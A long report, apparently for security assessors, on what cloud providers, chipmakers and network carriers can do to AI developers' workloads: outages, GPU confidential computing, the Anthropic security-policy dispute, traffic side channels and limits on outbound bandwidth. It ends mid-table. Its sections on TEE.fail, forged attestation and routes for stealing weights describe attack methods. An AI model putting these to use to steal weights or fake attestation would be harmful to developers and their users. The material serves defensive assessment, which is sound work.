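In May 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted much of the computing environment of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. According to Google, its staff had left a field blank in early 2023 when they used an internal tool to set up one of the fund's private clouds. The tool treated the blank as a one-year term, and the system automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning because Google sent warnings only for deletions that customers requested.

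UniSuper members could not use their online accounts for about a week. The private cloud spanned two of Google's zones, but one deletion removed both parts, so the duplicate gave no protection. Backups made recovery possible. The two companies first credited backups that UniSuper kept with another provider, and Google later added that backups in its own storage service had also survived.

The deletion affected only one customer, and it happened without anyone deciding on it that day. A deliberate deletion could also affect a single customer. The important precaution for an AI developer is to keep a recent checkpoint, along with the code and settings needed to use it, in an account that the same provider can't delete.

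The AWS outage of October 2025 was much broader but did less to machines that were already running. On the night of October 19, Pacific time, a fault in an automated system erased the network address of DynamoDB, a widely used database service, in AWS's northern Virginia region. Customers could not reach the database normally for nearly three hours. The system that starts virtual machines depended on DynamoDB and fell so far behind that launches did not fully recover until about 14 hours after the outage began.

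AWS said that virtual machines launched before the outage stayed healthy, though some services behind its load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, had connection errors. A training run already in progress could have continued if it didn't depend on a failed service. The main risk would have been losing a machine and being unable to replace it.

If a tenant has no spare machines, a provider that refused to start new ones could halt the largest runs within hours, while a small run might finish unaffected. At the Lablup cluster's rate of one failure every 56 hours, the chance of at least one failure in 14 hours is 1 − e^(−14/56), or about 22%. At the rate Salpekar and colleagues estimated for 100,000 GPUs, a run would have about 47 failures in the same period. A restart on the same machine clears many of these failures, and a tenant can keep spare machines running to cover the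 rest.

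## Testing the claim that the provider cannot see inside: confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing aims to protect a tenant's workload from the cloud provider as a company, as well as from its employees. The processors prevent whoever runs the host machine from reading the workload's memory, and they sign a report that lets the tenant check this remotely, which is called attestation. If both work, the tenant no longer has to trust the provider's staff, hypervisor or management with its secrets, but it does have to trust the chipmakers.

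### How a protected GPU starts work

NVIDIA introduced this feature with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and its Blackwell GPUs have it too. The GPU can't provide the protection alone. It needs an Intel or AMD CPU that can shield a whole virtual machine from its host. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later version of their H100 study, traced most of the steps by which a protected workload starts:

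1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.
2. The GPU starts, running only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The NVIDIA driver inside the protected machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, using a method that keeps it hidden from anyone watching the exchange. On an H100 they derive 44 separate keys from it, for different kinds of traffic.
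4. From then on, they encrypt the data they send each other. The sender puts it in a shared staging area that the host can see, and the receiver collects and decrypts it. A running count makes the receiver reject any old message that the host sends again.
5. The GPU closes a firewall around its own memory. On these data center GPUs, the data there is not encrypted, but the chip refuses the host's requests to read it.
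6. The GPU signs a report with 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The tenant's software compares them with reference values from NVIDIA.
7. If the report passes, the tenant's key server, which should run somewhere the provider doesn't control, sends the key that decrypts the model weights. Until then, the provider has only an encrypted file.

The secrecy of the weights depends on the last step, which the tenant has to build itself. The driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, but according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), users can set this mark by hand, so a careless tenant could skip the check. A tenant that keeps an unencrypted copy of the weights in the provider's storage gains little from any of the seven steps.

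Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read all the GPU's control settings from the host, which took about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned a value fell from 7.9% with protection off to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, with it on. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of these settings do, and the researchers asked it to explain why those 1,042 fields stay readable.

### Who vouches for the chips

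Each GPU contains a unique secret key from the factory. The chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign the attestation report. A chain of certificates links that second key to NVIDIA's root certificate. Intel or AMD vouches for the CPU in a similar way, so the tenant relies on at least two chip makers.

NVIDIA also runs two online services that the tenant's software consults. One supplies the reference values for each firmware and driver version. The other shows whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate, which it might do after someone steals a key or finds a serious flaw.

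Revocation also gives NVIDIA some power over protected workloads. If NVIDIA revoked the certificates of a cluster's GPUs, a tenant's key server that checks for revocation would not release the key to the weights, and the AI model couldn't start there again. Because the chain includes one certificate for the individual GPU and another for the GPU model, NVIDIA could in principle block a single chip or an entire product line. This is inferred from the design, and NVIDIA is not known to have used revocation against a customer.

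Revoking a certificate doesn't switch off the GPU, and it affects a running job only if the tenant checks again. A tenant that writes its own checking software can ignore the revocation, but it then risks trusting a compromised chip. It is less free to do this if its customers insist on a clean report. An assessor should ask how often the tenant repeats the check and what happens if NVIDIA's service doesn't respond. If the software treats no response as a failed check, an outage at NVIDIA could stop the tenant's work.

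Some cloud companies, including Google and AWS, design their own AI chips. The company that runs a machine with those chips may also be the one that certifies it, in which case a valid attestation report gives the tenant much weaker grounds for trust.

### What the host can still do

Confidential computing limits the power to inspect or copy a workload but barely affects the power to stop or reassign it. Gu and colleagues write that it does not address availability, and that whoever controls the host can deny service "at will."

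| Power | What the provider can still do | What the protection prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Cut power or the network, delete the virtual machine, detach the GPU | Nothing |
| Reassign | Give the GPU to another customer | Passing on the old workload, because the GPU first erases its keys and memory |
| Inspect | Measure power use and the timing and volume of traffic | Reading weights, prompts and answers in memory |
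| Copy | Copy encrypted memory and encrypted files | Using the copies without the key |

Nertney and Mandakolathur also say that NVIDIA does not try to prevent a host from disconnecting the GPU's power or the tenant's network. The tenant can lose slightly more than usual in a sudden stop, because the keys disappear with the virtual machine and nobody can recover the contents of its memory. The tenant therefore needs recent checkpoints, encrypted with its own key.

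The provider can still learn something about the work. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a protected GPU limits the server's management controller to basic health readings and turns off the performance counters that could reveal what the chip is doing. But Gu and colleagues found that most of the information accompanying the driver's commands was unencrypted. A host could see when commands ran, and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop some. Large transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal their size.

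None of these leaks exposed a model's weights, and the researchers reported all of them to NVIDIA. However, they couldn't establish how well the system protects CUDA, the software through which AI programs send most of their code and data to the GPU, because NVIDIA keeps the relevant parts closed. The evidence that a provider can't read this traffic therefore depends partly on NVIDIA's own claims.

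### What it costs on Blackwell

Tenants have a reason to leave protection off if its overhead is high. Two pairs of researchers measured that overhead in 2026. Both pairs work for companies in the confidential computing business, so they have an interest in showing that the overhead is low, but both also published some unfavorable results.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested NVIDIA's B300 for Phala Network. Matrix multiplication, the bulk of the arithmetic in AI, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. But models lost 13% to 27% of their throughput when serving a heavy load of requests, and about 1% at a light, fixed rate.

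The slowdown comes from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. Each transfer through the encrypted staging area takes about 330 microseconds to set up, regardless of size, and transfers that would normally overlap have to wait for one another. In one test, 1,138 small transfers each took about 1.36 milliseconds longer than usual, which accounted for 1.54 seconds of the 1.56-second slowdown.

Common serving software makes the problem worse by default, because it is designed to send back one result while preparing the next. Turning off this feature raised one model's output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens (word fragments) per second. An unprotected machine produced 4,522, so the loss fell from about 21% to 9%. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

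Asad and Grunseid (2026) reported a more favorable headline figure for Confidential.ai in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. On a server with eight B200 GPUs, well-configured serving lost only 1% to 3% of its performance. They also measured losses of 30% to 40%, mainly with serving software that nobody had adapted to confidential computing.

The two papers give the same cause for the loss and differ mostly in software and workload. Asad and Grunseid used modified software and tested long answers, which spread the overhead of encrypted traffic over more work. Their loss was 14% with answers of 256 tokens and, in repeated runs, about 3% with answers of 2,048 tokens. A tenant with short answers and standard software should therefore expect results closer to Yin and Wang's.

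A service that needs 1,000 unprotected GPUs would need about 1,030 if protection reduced throughput by 3%, and 1,370 if it reduced throughput by 27%. The slowdown in training is harder to reduce by tuning. Asad and Grunseid found that protected training steps on eight GPUs took 11% to 13% longer, and 24% longer with a less precise number format. They attribute the whole difference to encrypting traffic between GPUs, which software settings can't remove.

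Confidential computing can also lengthen an outage. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with the standard software, although the same hardware could normally move that much data in well under a minute. Their own loader took 8.4 seconds. A tenant without a similar loader would take longer to resume work after a provider stops its service.

Asad and Grunseid state that they did not test whether the protection works. Both benchmarks are evidence that it is practical for a tenant to try to stop a provider from seeing inside, but not that the attempt succeeds.

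### Links between GPUs

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange data through switches inside the server. On a B300 server, the provider runs a program called Fabric Manager that divides eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight for different tenants. When Yin and Wang ran two protected tenants at once, each could see only its own two GPUs.

The tenants could verify their virtual machines and GPUs and see whether the links appeared healthy, but they could not verify which version of Fabric Manager the provider ran, how the provider had configured it, or the routing tables that determine where traffic goes. Tenants have to trust the provider on these, even when all their attestation reports pass.

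This gap probably matters more for stopping work than for reading it. Blackwell encrypts traffic between a protected tenant's GPUs, so misrouted data should be unreadable, but a provider could easily disrupt the job by changing the routes. Hopper GPUs don't encrypt this traffic. NVIDIA instead assigns all eight GPUs and their four switches to one tenant, so privacy depends on nobody else having access to those links. Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and moving Fabric Manager into its own protected machine, which tenants could then attest.

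Support for using several GPUs in one protected machine is recent. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA allowed only one Blackwell GPU per protected machine and called the limit temporary. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were using eight B200s together, with nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. Upstage's 102-billion-parameter model takes about 0.2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so many large models can run inside one protected server.

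Training runs across thousands of servers, however, normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets the network card read GPU memory directly. According to both NVIDIA's release notes and Asad and Grunseid, it doesn't work with this protection. Data has to pass through the CPU's encrypted staging area instead, at roughly 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU in their tests, while the network links in large clusters often carry 50 gigabytes per second. A provider's claim that it can't see inside is therefore much more plausible for a service answering users than for a very large training run.

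NVIDIA says its next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that the company announced the feature in January 2026, with partners' systems due in the second half of the year. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* later reported that the platform was in full production and would encrypt data on the rack's internal links. These claims come from the vendor, and neither 2026 benchmark covers the new hardware. A run on 100,000 GPUs would need nearly 1,400 such racks, so an assessor should ask what protects the traffic between them.

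### TEE.fail and the provider's physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the CPU side of the system. They placed a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard to record the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device cost under $1,000 in ordinary electronic parts, whereas earlier work had priced such a setup at around $170,000.

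The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest protections. In some cases these included attestation signing keys from fully updated machines. With a stolen signing key, they could run AI workloads on NVIDIA GPUs without protection and still pass attestation. SecurityWeek explains that they didn't need to break into the GPU, because NVIDIA's scheme relies on the protected virtual machine. Two similar attacks a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only with an older type of memory.

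The attack described in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier 2025) requires physical access to the server and control of the host's operating system. An outside hacker would struggle to get both, but a provider that runs its own building has them from the start. The attack therefore most weakens the claim that the provider can't see inside. A tenant might notice the server going down while someone installed the device used in the attack, but not if the provider had installed it before the tenant arrived.

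If the tenant's software accepts a report from any genuine CPU, an attacker could also use a signing key stolen from one machine to help an unprotected machine elsewhere pass as safe. A tenant can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from machines on a list and finding out who can open those machines.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, SC Media reports. Both treat physical attacks of this kind as outside what they promise their products will stop. NVIDIA's white paper, published two months before the attack, lists a broader goal of ensuring that devices placed on memory connections cannot leak data or code. But Nertney and Mandakolathur leave protection of the CPU's memory to the CPU makers, so that goal depends on suppliers who don't share it.

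Gu and colleagues cite other published attacks on AMD's protected virtual machines from 2022 to 2025, and on Intel's from 2023 to 2026. Protecting against many of these attacks requires prompt updates to firmware or to the CPU's built-in code, so a passing report is good evidence only if the tenant rejects outdated versions. No fix is planned for TEE.fail, and the main defense against it is still control over who can reach the hardware.

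### Whether Anthropic's promises cover its cloud providers

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that its Claude models would run in Microsoft's data centers as well as Amazon's and Google's. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, responded with *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's public statement of how it will manage the risks of its models.

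The text in dispute was version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). For models that needed the ASL-3 security standard, the company said it would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." The policy included corporate espionage teams among those attackers but excluded "sophisticated insiders," whom it defined as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

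Habryka argued that Anthropic sends its weights to many ordinary data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that a senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to open the machines and conceal the visit. He thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could then extract the weights. He concluded that Anthropic wasn't protected from corporate espionage teams at three of the world's largest companies, all of which he considered more motivated than most to obtain its weights.

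Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He gave about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He also said Anthropic's choice wasn't especially reckless, but he complained that the policy promised something the company wasn't doing.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Habryka later reported that Clinton had replied again, saying that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders answered the concern.

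Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the policy didn't cover this threat, and doubted that executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level. At that level, he was mainly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups. But he understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and said he didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems instead.

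This difference matters for a data center executive who may be able to reach the machines without having permission to see the weights. Under the policy's wording, that executive could be an excluded insider, but under Karnofsky's reading the executive is not an insider, so Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage would still apply. Habryka pointed this out and concluded that Anthropic was in breach even on Karnofsky's terms. Karnofsky guessed that people without authorization would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but wasn't confident.

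Another commenter defended the providers, citing AWS's ban on staff logins and NCC Group's review of it. This evidence doesn't rebut Habryka's argument, which assumes that someone opens the machine, because the review excluded physical security. Habryka in turn cited an Anthropic paper on confidential inference, which means serving a model so that the machine's operator can't read the weights or the users' requests. He inferred from its recommendations that Anthropic's data centers didn't yet follow them. This is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic could also have recommended measures that its suppliers had partly adopted.

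The two sides never agreed on whether provider staff counted as insiders, although Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky said whether Claude's weights were in protected memory on the partners' machines, which would have helped to settle how hard the weights would be to steal. TEE.fail, disclosed only weeks earlier, supports Habryka's view that physical access can defeat current protections, but the researchers didn't test it on Anthropic's systems.

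The policy's wording changed before the dispute. According to Anthropic, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until May 14, 2025. On that date, version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a government was behind them.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the version of February 24, 2026 as a substantial update. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and is organized around recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with the ASL levels in an appendix. The 2025 footnote is therefore no longer a reliable guide to what Anthropic promises. An assessor should look in the current policy and the latest risk report for an explicit statement about cloud providers' staff and executives,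 and ask other AI developers how their policies define "insider."

### A checklist for the provider's claim

The first two questions below matter most. If the protection is off, or the provider holds the key to the weights, the provider can get in regardless of the answers to the others.

| Question | Convincing answer | What a weak answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is protection on for this workload? | The tenant's own software checks a fresh report from every CPU and GPU at each start | The provider may offer the feature without this tenant using it |
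| Who can release the key to the weights? | Only the tenant, from a system outside the provider's control, after the check | The provider can decrypt the stored model |
| Who certifies the chips? | Companies independent of the provider | The provider may be vouching for itself |
| What software does the report cover? | Code that the tenant wrote, or can inspect and match to the report | The provider's own program inside the protected machine could read or send out the data |
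| Which versions does the tenant reject? | Anything revoked or below a stated minimum | Attacks that an update would have stopped |
| How many GPUs does it cover? | All of them, with encrypted links between them | Unencrypted traffic, or routes that the tenant can't check |
| Are checkpoints and logs encrypted too? | Yes, with keys that only the tenant holds | The provider can copy the model from storage |
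| Who can open the servers? | Named people, with notice to the tenant, and only listed machines pass the check | Physical attacks such as TEE.fail |
| Whom does "cannot see" include? | Staff, contractors, executives and the company itself | The claim may cover only ordinary employees |
| What can the provider still do? | It admits that it can stop the work, reassign the machines and measure activity | The tenant may mistake secrecy for control |

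## Checking what network carriers and interconnects can cut or observe

Encryption can hide a workload's contents from the companies that carry its traffic, but those companies can still measure the traffic and cut the connection. The effect of a cut depends on which network is cut. A fast fabric joins the chips inside a cluster, long-distance fiber joins clusters at different sites, and the public internet connects users to a finished service.

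| Network | Usual operator | Effect of a cut on training | Effect of a cut on inference | Time to reroute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric inside a cluster | Cluster provider | Halts a synchronous job that uses the affected machines | Stops any copy of a model that spans the affected servers | Seconds or less over a spare path; minutes if the job must restart elsewhere |
| Fiber between sites | Cloud company, on its own or leased fiber, or a carrier | Halts a synchronous run that spans the sites; barely affects a run at one site | Usually small, because each site has its own copy of the model | Seconds or less over a spare route; hours to days to repair a cable |
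| Public internet | Several carriers, often with a filtering company in front | Small once the data is on site | Users lose the service | Seconds to minutes between carriers; minutes to hours to bypass a filtering company |

The rerouting times are estimates from common practice, and the short ones apply only if a spare path already exists. An assessor should ask when the operator last tested that path.

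### Links between chips

In Microsoft's Fairwater data centers, GPUs exchange about 1.8 terabytes per second within a rack and 0.1 terabytes (800 gigabits) per second between racks, according to *Infinite scale* (Microsoft, 2025). No ordinary outside connection can replace links this fast, so a job that loses them has to restart on other machines or wait.

The cluster provider normally runs the switches, without a carrier. It can halt one tenant's job by closing ports or changing routes, just as it can through the network rules in a cloud account. The tenant may not be able to check those routes through attestation. The switch maker may also have some influence if it writes the switches' software. Microsoft reduces its dependence on any one maker by running its own operating system, SONiC, on standard switches.

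Some network fabrics limit how far a single fault can spread. Google Cloud describes one, Virgo, as having several parallel planes under independent control, so a failure in one should leave the others working. An assessor should still ask whether one administrator can change all the planes at once.

### Why training across sites needs private fiber

In conventional training across several sites, each site works on different data, then combines its proposed weight changes with those from the other sites before the next step. These changes take up about as much space as the model itself. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) calculated the bandwidth needed to train a small model, with 5 billion weights, across eight data centers. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, the links need 198 gigabits per second if each step takes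 one second, or 40 if it takes five.

If the requirement grows in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model with five-second steps would need 8 terabits per second. That is far more than a site would normally buy as internet service. Shared lines also have unpredictable delays, and every site has to wait for the slowest exchange.

Microsoft has built a private network for such work. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that it joins Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart. *Multicluster training*, a set of online notes, quotes Scott Guthrie, head of Microsoft's cloud and AI group, as saying that the network supports up to 400 terabits per second. That is 50 times the 8 terabits in the example above, but it covers the whole network, and the link between any two sites may carry much less.

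Neighboring buildings can have faster links. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Guthrie told the podcaster Patel that another Fairwater building near Atlanta would connect to the first over a network of one petabit (1,000 terabits) per second. @Scale's *Building the Backbone of AI* (2026) describes a cluster in New Albany, Ohio, whose buildings all lie within a five-kilometer radius, so its operator needs no long-distance carrier to connect them.

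Whether a fiber cut would stop a run depends on how the developer has divided the work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Patel that one training job can use the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites together. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* says instead that pre-training, the main first stage, typically stays at one site, while reinforcement learning and evaluation can run elsewhere. Nadella is the better authority on what the network can do, especially since the magazine says AI helped write its article, but he did not say which runs span the two sites.

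A reinforcement learning job can train a model in one data center and run the model's attempts at tasks in another. If someone cut the link between them, the second site could keep making attempts for a while, but with increasingly outdated weights. *TensorHub* (2026) measured a job split this way. Each GPU at the second site waited 7.8 seconds for new weights during a 68-second training step. Better transfer software cut the wait to 2.5 seconds for two of the GPUs, and the rest could then copy the weights locally.

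Who can cut a data center's network links depends partly on who owns the fiber. Microsoft built some of its cable and acquired the rest years ago, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Few outsiders can deliberately disconnect a company that owns its cable, but long routes also need amplifiers every 80 to 100 kilometers, often in small unstaffed buildings. Other companies rent from carriers such as Zayo, which Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* describes as a supplier for AI spread over several sites.

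Some customers rent "dark fiber," a bare strand of glass that they connect to their own equipment. They can then encrypt everything that crosses it, but the carrier can still unplug the strand or delay a repair. Two leases also don't guarantee two separate routes, because carriers often lay cables in the same trench. An assessor should ask for route maps as well as contracts.

Congestion can slow a run even when the cable is intact. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) describes how traffic from another data center collides with local traffic at its destination. The sender reacts too slowly, so the switches drop large amounts of data. Temporarily storing that data instead of dropping it shortened training steps by up to 14%. A network operator could therefore slow a run by deliberately causing congestion.

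### Training that tolerates weak links

Google researchers designed DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) to need much less traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps before the sites combine their results. If every site starts with weights θ and site m ends with θₘ, the shared update comes from the average of θ − θₘ over all sites. Exchanging updates once every H steps, instead of at every step, divides the total traffic by H. A later version sends the model in pieces, which also lowers peak traffic. In both versions, a broken link at one site could still hold up the others.

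Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes most of that waiting. A central program called the syncer merges updates from the sites that respond, even if only one does. A site that loses its connection can keep training alone and catch up later. In the 5-billion-parameter example, the method lowers the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 3.3, or to 0.84 if the sites also compress their updates.

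*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a test of its training method on a 12-billion-parameter model at sites across the United States. It reports that the sites needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can supply, and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The bandwidth figure is more informative than the speed comparison, which the full paper calls "somewhat contrived" because a real conventional run would have had more bandwidth reserved for it.

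Douillard and colleagues found that models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, but *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that DiLoCo's results get worse with more sites or more steps between exchanges. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained on three supercomputers. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps added only 6% communication overhead, but the model's final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a version trained in one place. All of these tests used models far smaller than a trillion parameters.

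*From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports that three US nuclear weapons laboratories have already trained models together on classified machines, sending weights to one another while each laboratory's data stays where it is. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training withstands communication failures better when the sites' copies of the model are allowed to differ slightly.

These methods make it harder for a fiber owner to stop a run, but they give other parties more control. Whoever operates the syncer can prevent the sites from combining their work. Each site also has a full copy of the model, so any site's operator may be able to copy it.

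### Companies between users and a service

Many online services use a company such as Cloudflare to filter out attacks and deliver pages faster. Cloudflare handles roughly 20% of global internet traffic, according to ThaiCERT's *Cloudflare Outage Causes Global Internet Disruption* (2025). Users' requests reach Cloudflare's machines first, so it can cut off a service even when the service's own servers are working.

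Cloudflare accidentally interrupted traffic through its network on November 18, 2025. According to Prince (2025), *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize automated traffic. The file then exceeded a 200-entry limit in the software that routes requests, so the software failed and users saw error pages. Prince writes that the failures began at 11:20 UTC and that most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) later gave a shorter duration, about two hours and ten minutes. It also describes a second failure, on December 5, that affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

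During Cloudflare's outage on November 18, 2025, news reports listed ChatGPT and Claude among the services that users had trouble reaching. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, found server errors rather than lost connections. The errors came from Cloudflare's machines, so an AI company's GPUs could have been running normally while few requests reached them.

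The outage also made it harder for customers to leave Cloudflare. Its login page depended on one of the failed services, so for parts of the day most customers who weren't already logged in could not change their settings. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) relays advice to use several providers of DNS, the system that translates a site's name into a network address. A tenant that uses another company for DNS can direct users around Cloudflare, but then loses Cloudflare's protection against attacks.

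Cloudflare can also act deliberately against one customer, as it did when it blocked the forum Kiwi Farms in 2022. Prince writes that users' encrypted connections end at Cloudflare's machines, so Cloudflare, unlike an ordinary carrier, could technically read the prompts and answers passing through them unless the service adds another layer of encryption.

### The reported Starlink cut-off in Ukraine

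In July 2025, Reuters reported that a carrier's owner had deliberately cut off a user during a war (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). According to three people familiar with the order, in September 2022 Elon Musk told a senior engineer at SpaceX, which controls the satellite internet service Starlink, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukrainian forces were trying to retake territory from Russia.

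Musk reportedly ordered a Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022, and engineers complied by deactivating at least a hundred terminals, according to *Reuters*, Brovko's summary for the Ukrainian news site Babel. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) says that surveillance drones suddenly went dark and artillery units had trouble aiming. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* notes that a Ukrainian military official told Reuters the cut-off caused a planned encirclement to fail, though Ukraine later retook the area. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate.

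If the report is right, one person's order cut off a chosen area, and only SpaceX's engineers had to cooperate. A large data center is harder to isolate because it usually has fiber from several carriers, whose owners would all have to act. A site is easier to cut off if it has only one connection, or if one company owns all of its connections. An assessor should therefore find out who ultimately owns each connection, not just which company bills for it.

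### What encrypted traffic reveals

A carrier that can't decrypt a connection can still record its endpoints, the amount of data sent in each direction and the timing of each packet. The endpoints often identify the companies involved, and the daily traffic pattern can help the carrier tell a service from a training run.

A carrier could also learn about a model from the traffic between training sites. In conventional training at two sites, each sends the other about one model's worth of data per step. If the carrier saw regular bursts of 2 terabytes in each direction, it could guess that the model had about a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, and the interval between bursts would show how long each step took. The developer could hide this pattern by keeping the link full of dummy data.

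*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested what a carrier could learn about a single chatbot conversation. The two Microsoft researchers had an AI model generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then sent each version 100 times to each of 28 AI models. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained software to recognize the money-laundering questions using only the size and timing of the encrypted packets, then tested it on versions it had not seen.

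Many chatbots send each token as soon as the model produces it, and encryption hides the token but not its length. Software can therefore look for target conversations in encrypted traffic. The best software scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models tested, where 100% means finding every target conversation with no false alarms.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected how well an observer would do with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that the observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. They urge caution about this projection, and the test was too small to confirm it. Even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated questions, zero false alarms would be statistically consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about one in 3,900. At that rate, an observer who found 20% of the target conversations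 would get about 13 false alarms for each correct result.

OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each part of an answer. In a test on one model, this lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but the researchers judged that it probably removed the practical risk from current techniques. Sending tokens in groups or adding dummy packets gave similar reductions in other tests, though dummy packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. All the results for the 28 models predate the fixes, so they don't show how exposed those companies' services are now.

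### Outbound limits as a brake on copying

A model's weights are much larger than its answers, so a limit on outbound traffic can slow theft of the weights without disrupting the service much. Copying S terabytes at B gigabits per second takes 8,000 × S/B seconds.

| Outbound limit | 2 terabytes (a trillion parameters at two bytes each) | 0.2 terabytes (about the size of Upstage's 102-billion-parameter model) |
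|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |

A service that produces a million tokens per second, at about 4.5 bytes each, sends roughly 36 megabits of text per second, plus whatever its software adds to each message. If the connection were limited to 36 megabits per second, a thief would need about five days to copy 2 terabytes, even using all of its capacity. Services that send images or video need much higher limits.

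The administrator of the firewall or router at the edge of the network holding the weights usually sets the limit. This may be the tenant, for a private network inside its cloud account, or the provider, for the underlying equipment. A carrier can cap the speed of the whole connection, but it can't distinguish encrypted weights from other encrypted data.

Anthropic said in May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 protections, that it had put preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its model weights. It did not publish the rate. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI was blocking outbound internet connections unless someone had approved them. A lab can use both measures, since blocking connections controls where data can go and limiting bandwidth controls how fast it leaves.

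Training across several sites conflicts with tight limits on the traffic leaving each site. At the 8 terabits per second in the earlier example, a 2-terabyte copy would reach another site in two seconds. At the 2 to 5 gigabits per second that Decoupled DiLoCo used, it would take between 53 minutes and 2.2 hours. The developer therefore has to limit traffic to the outside world at every connected site, because a thief could move the copy to the site with the weakest limit and send it out from there.

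Compressing the model to a quarter as many bits per weight also shortens the transfer, from 18.5 days to 4.6 at 10 megabits per second. A bandwidth limit does not stop someone who carries out a drive or an administrator who can raise the limit. An assessor should ask who can change the limit, whether a second person has to approve the change, and how quickly someone would investigate a connection that stayed at its limit for hours.

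## Reading the contract against the technical levers

An administrator who can raise a bandwidth limit, read a disk or close an account may have promised the tenant not to. A provider may also hold a contractual right that it has no technical means of using. An assessor therefore has to read the contract alongside the list of levers.

### What the public terms allow

Most customers accept a cloud provider's standard terms. The table compares AWS's customer agreement (2026), Google Cloud's terms in force in April 2026, and CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), which the company still publishes.

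| Clause | AWS | Google Cloud | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
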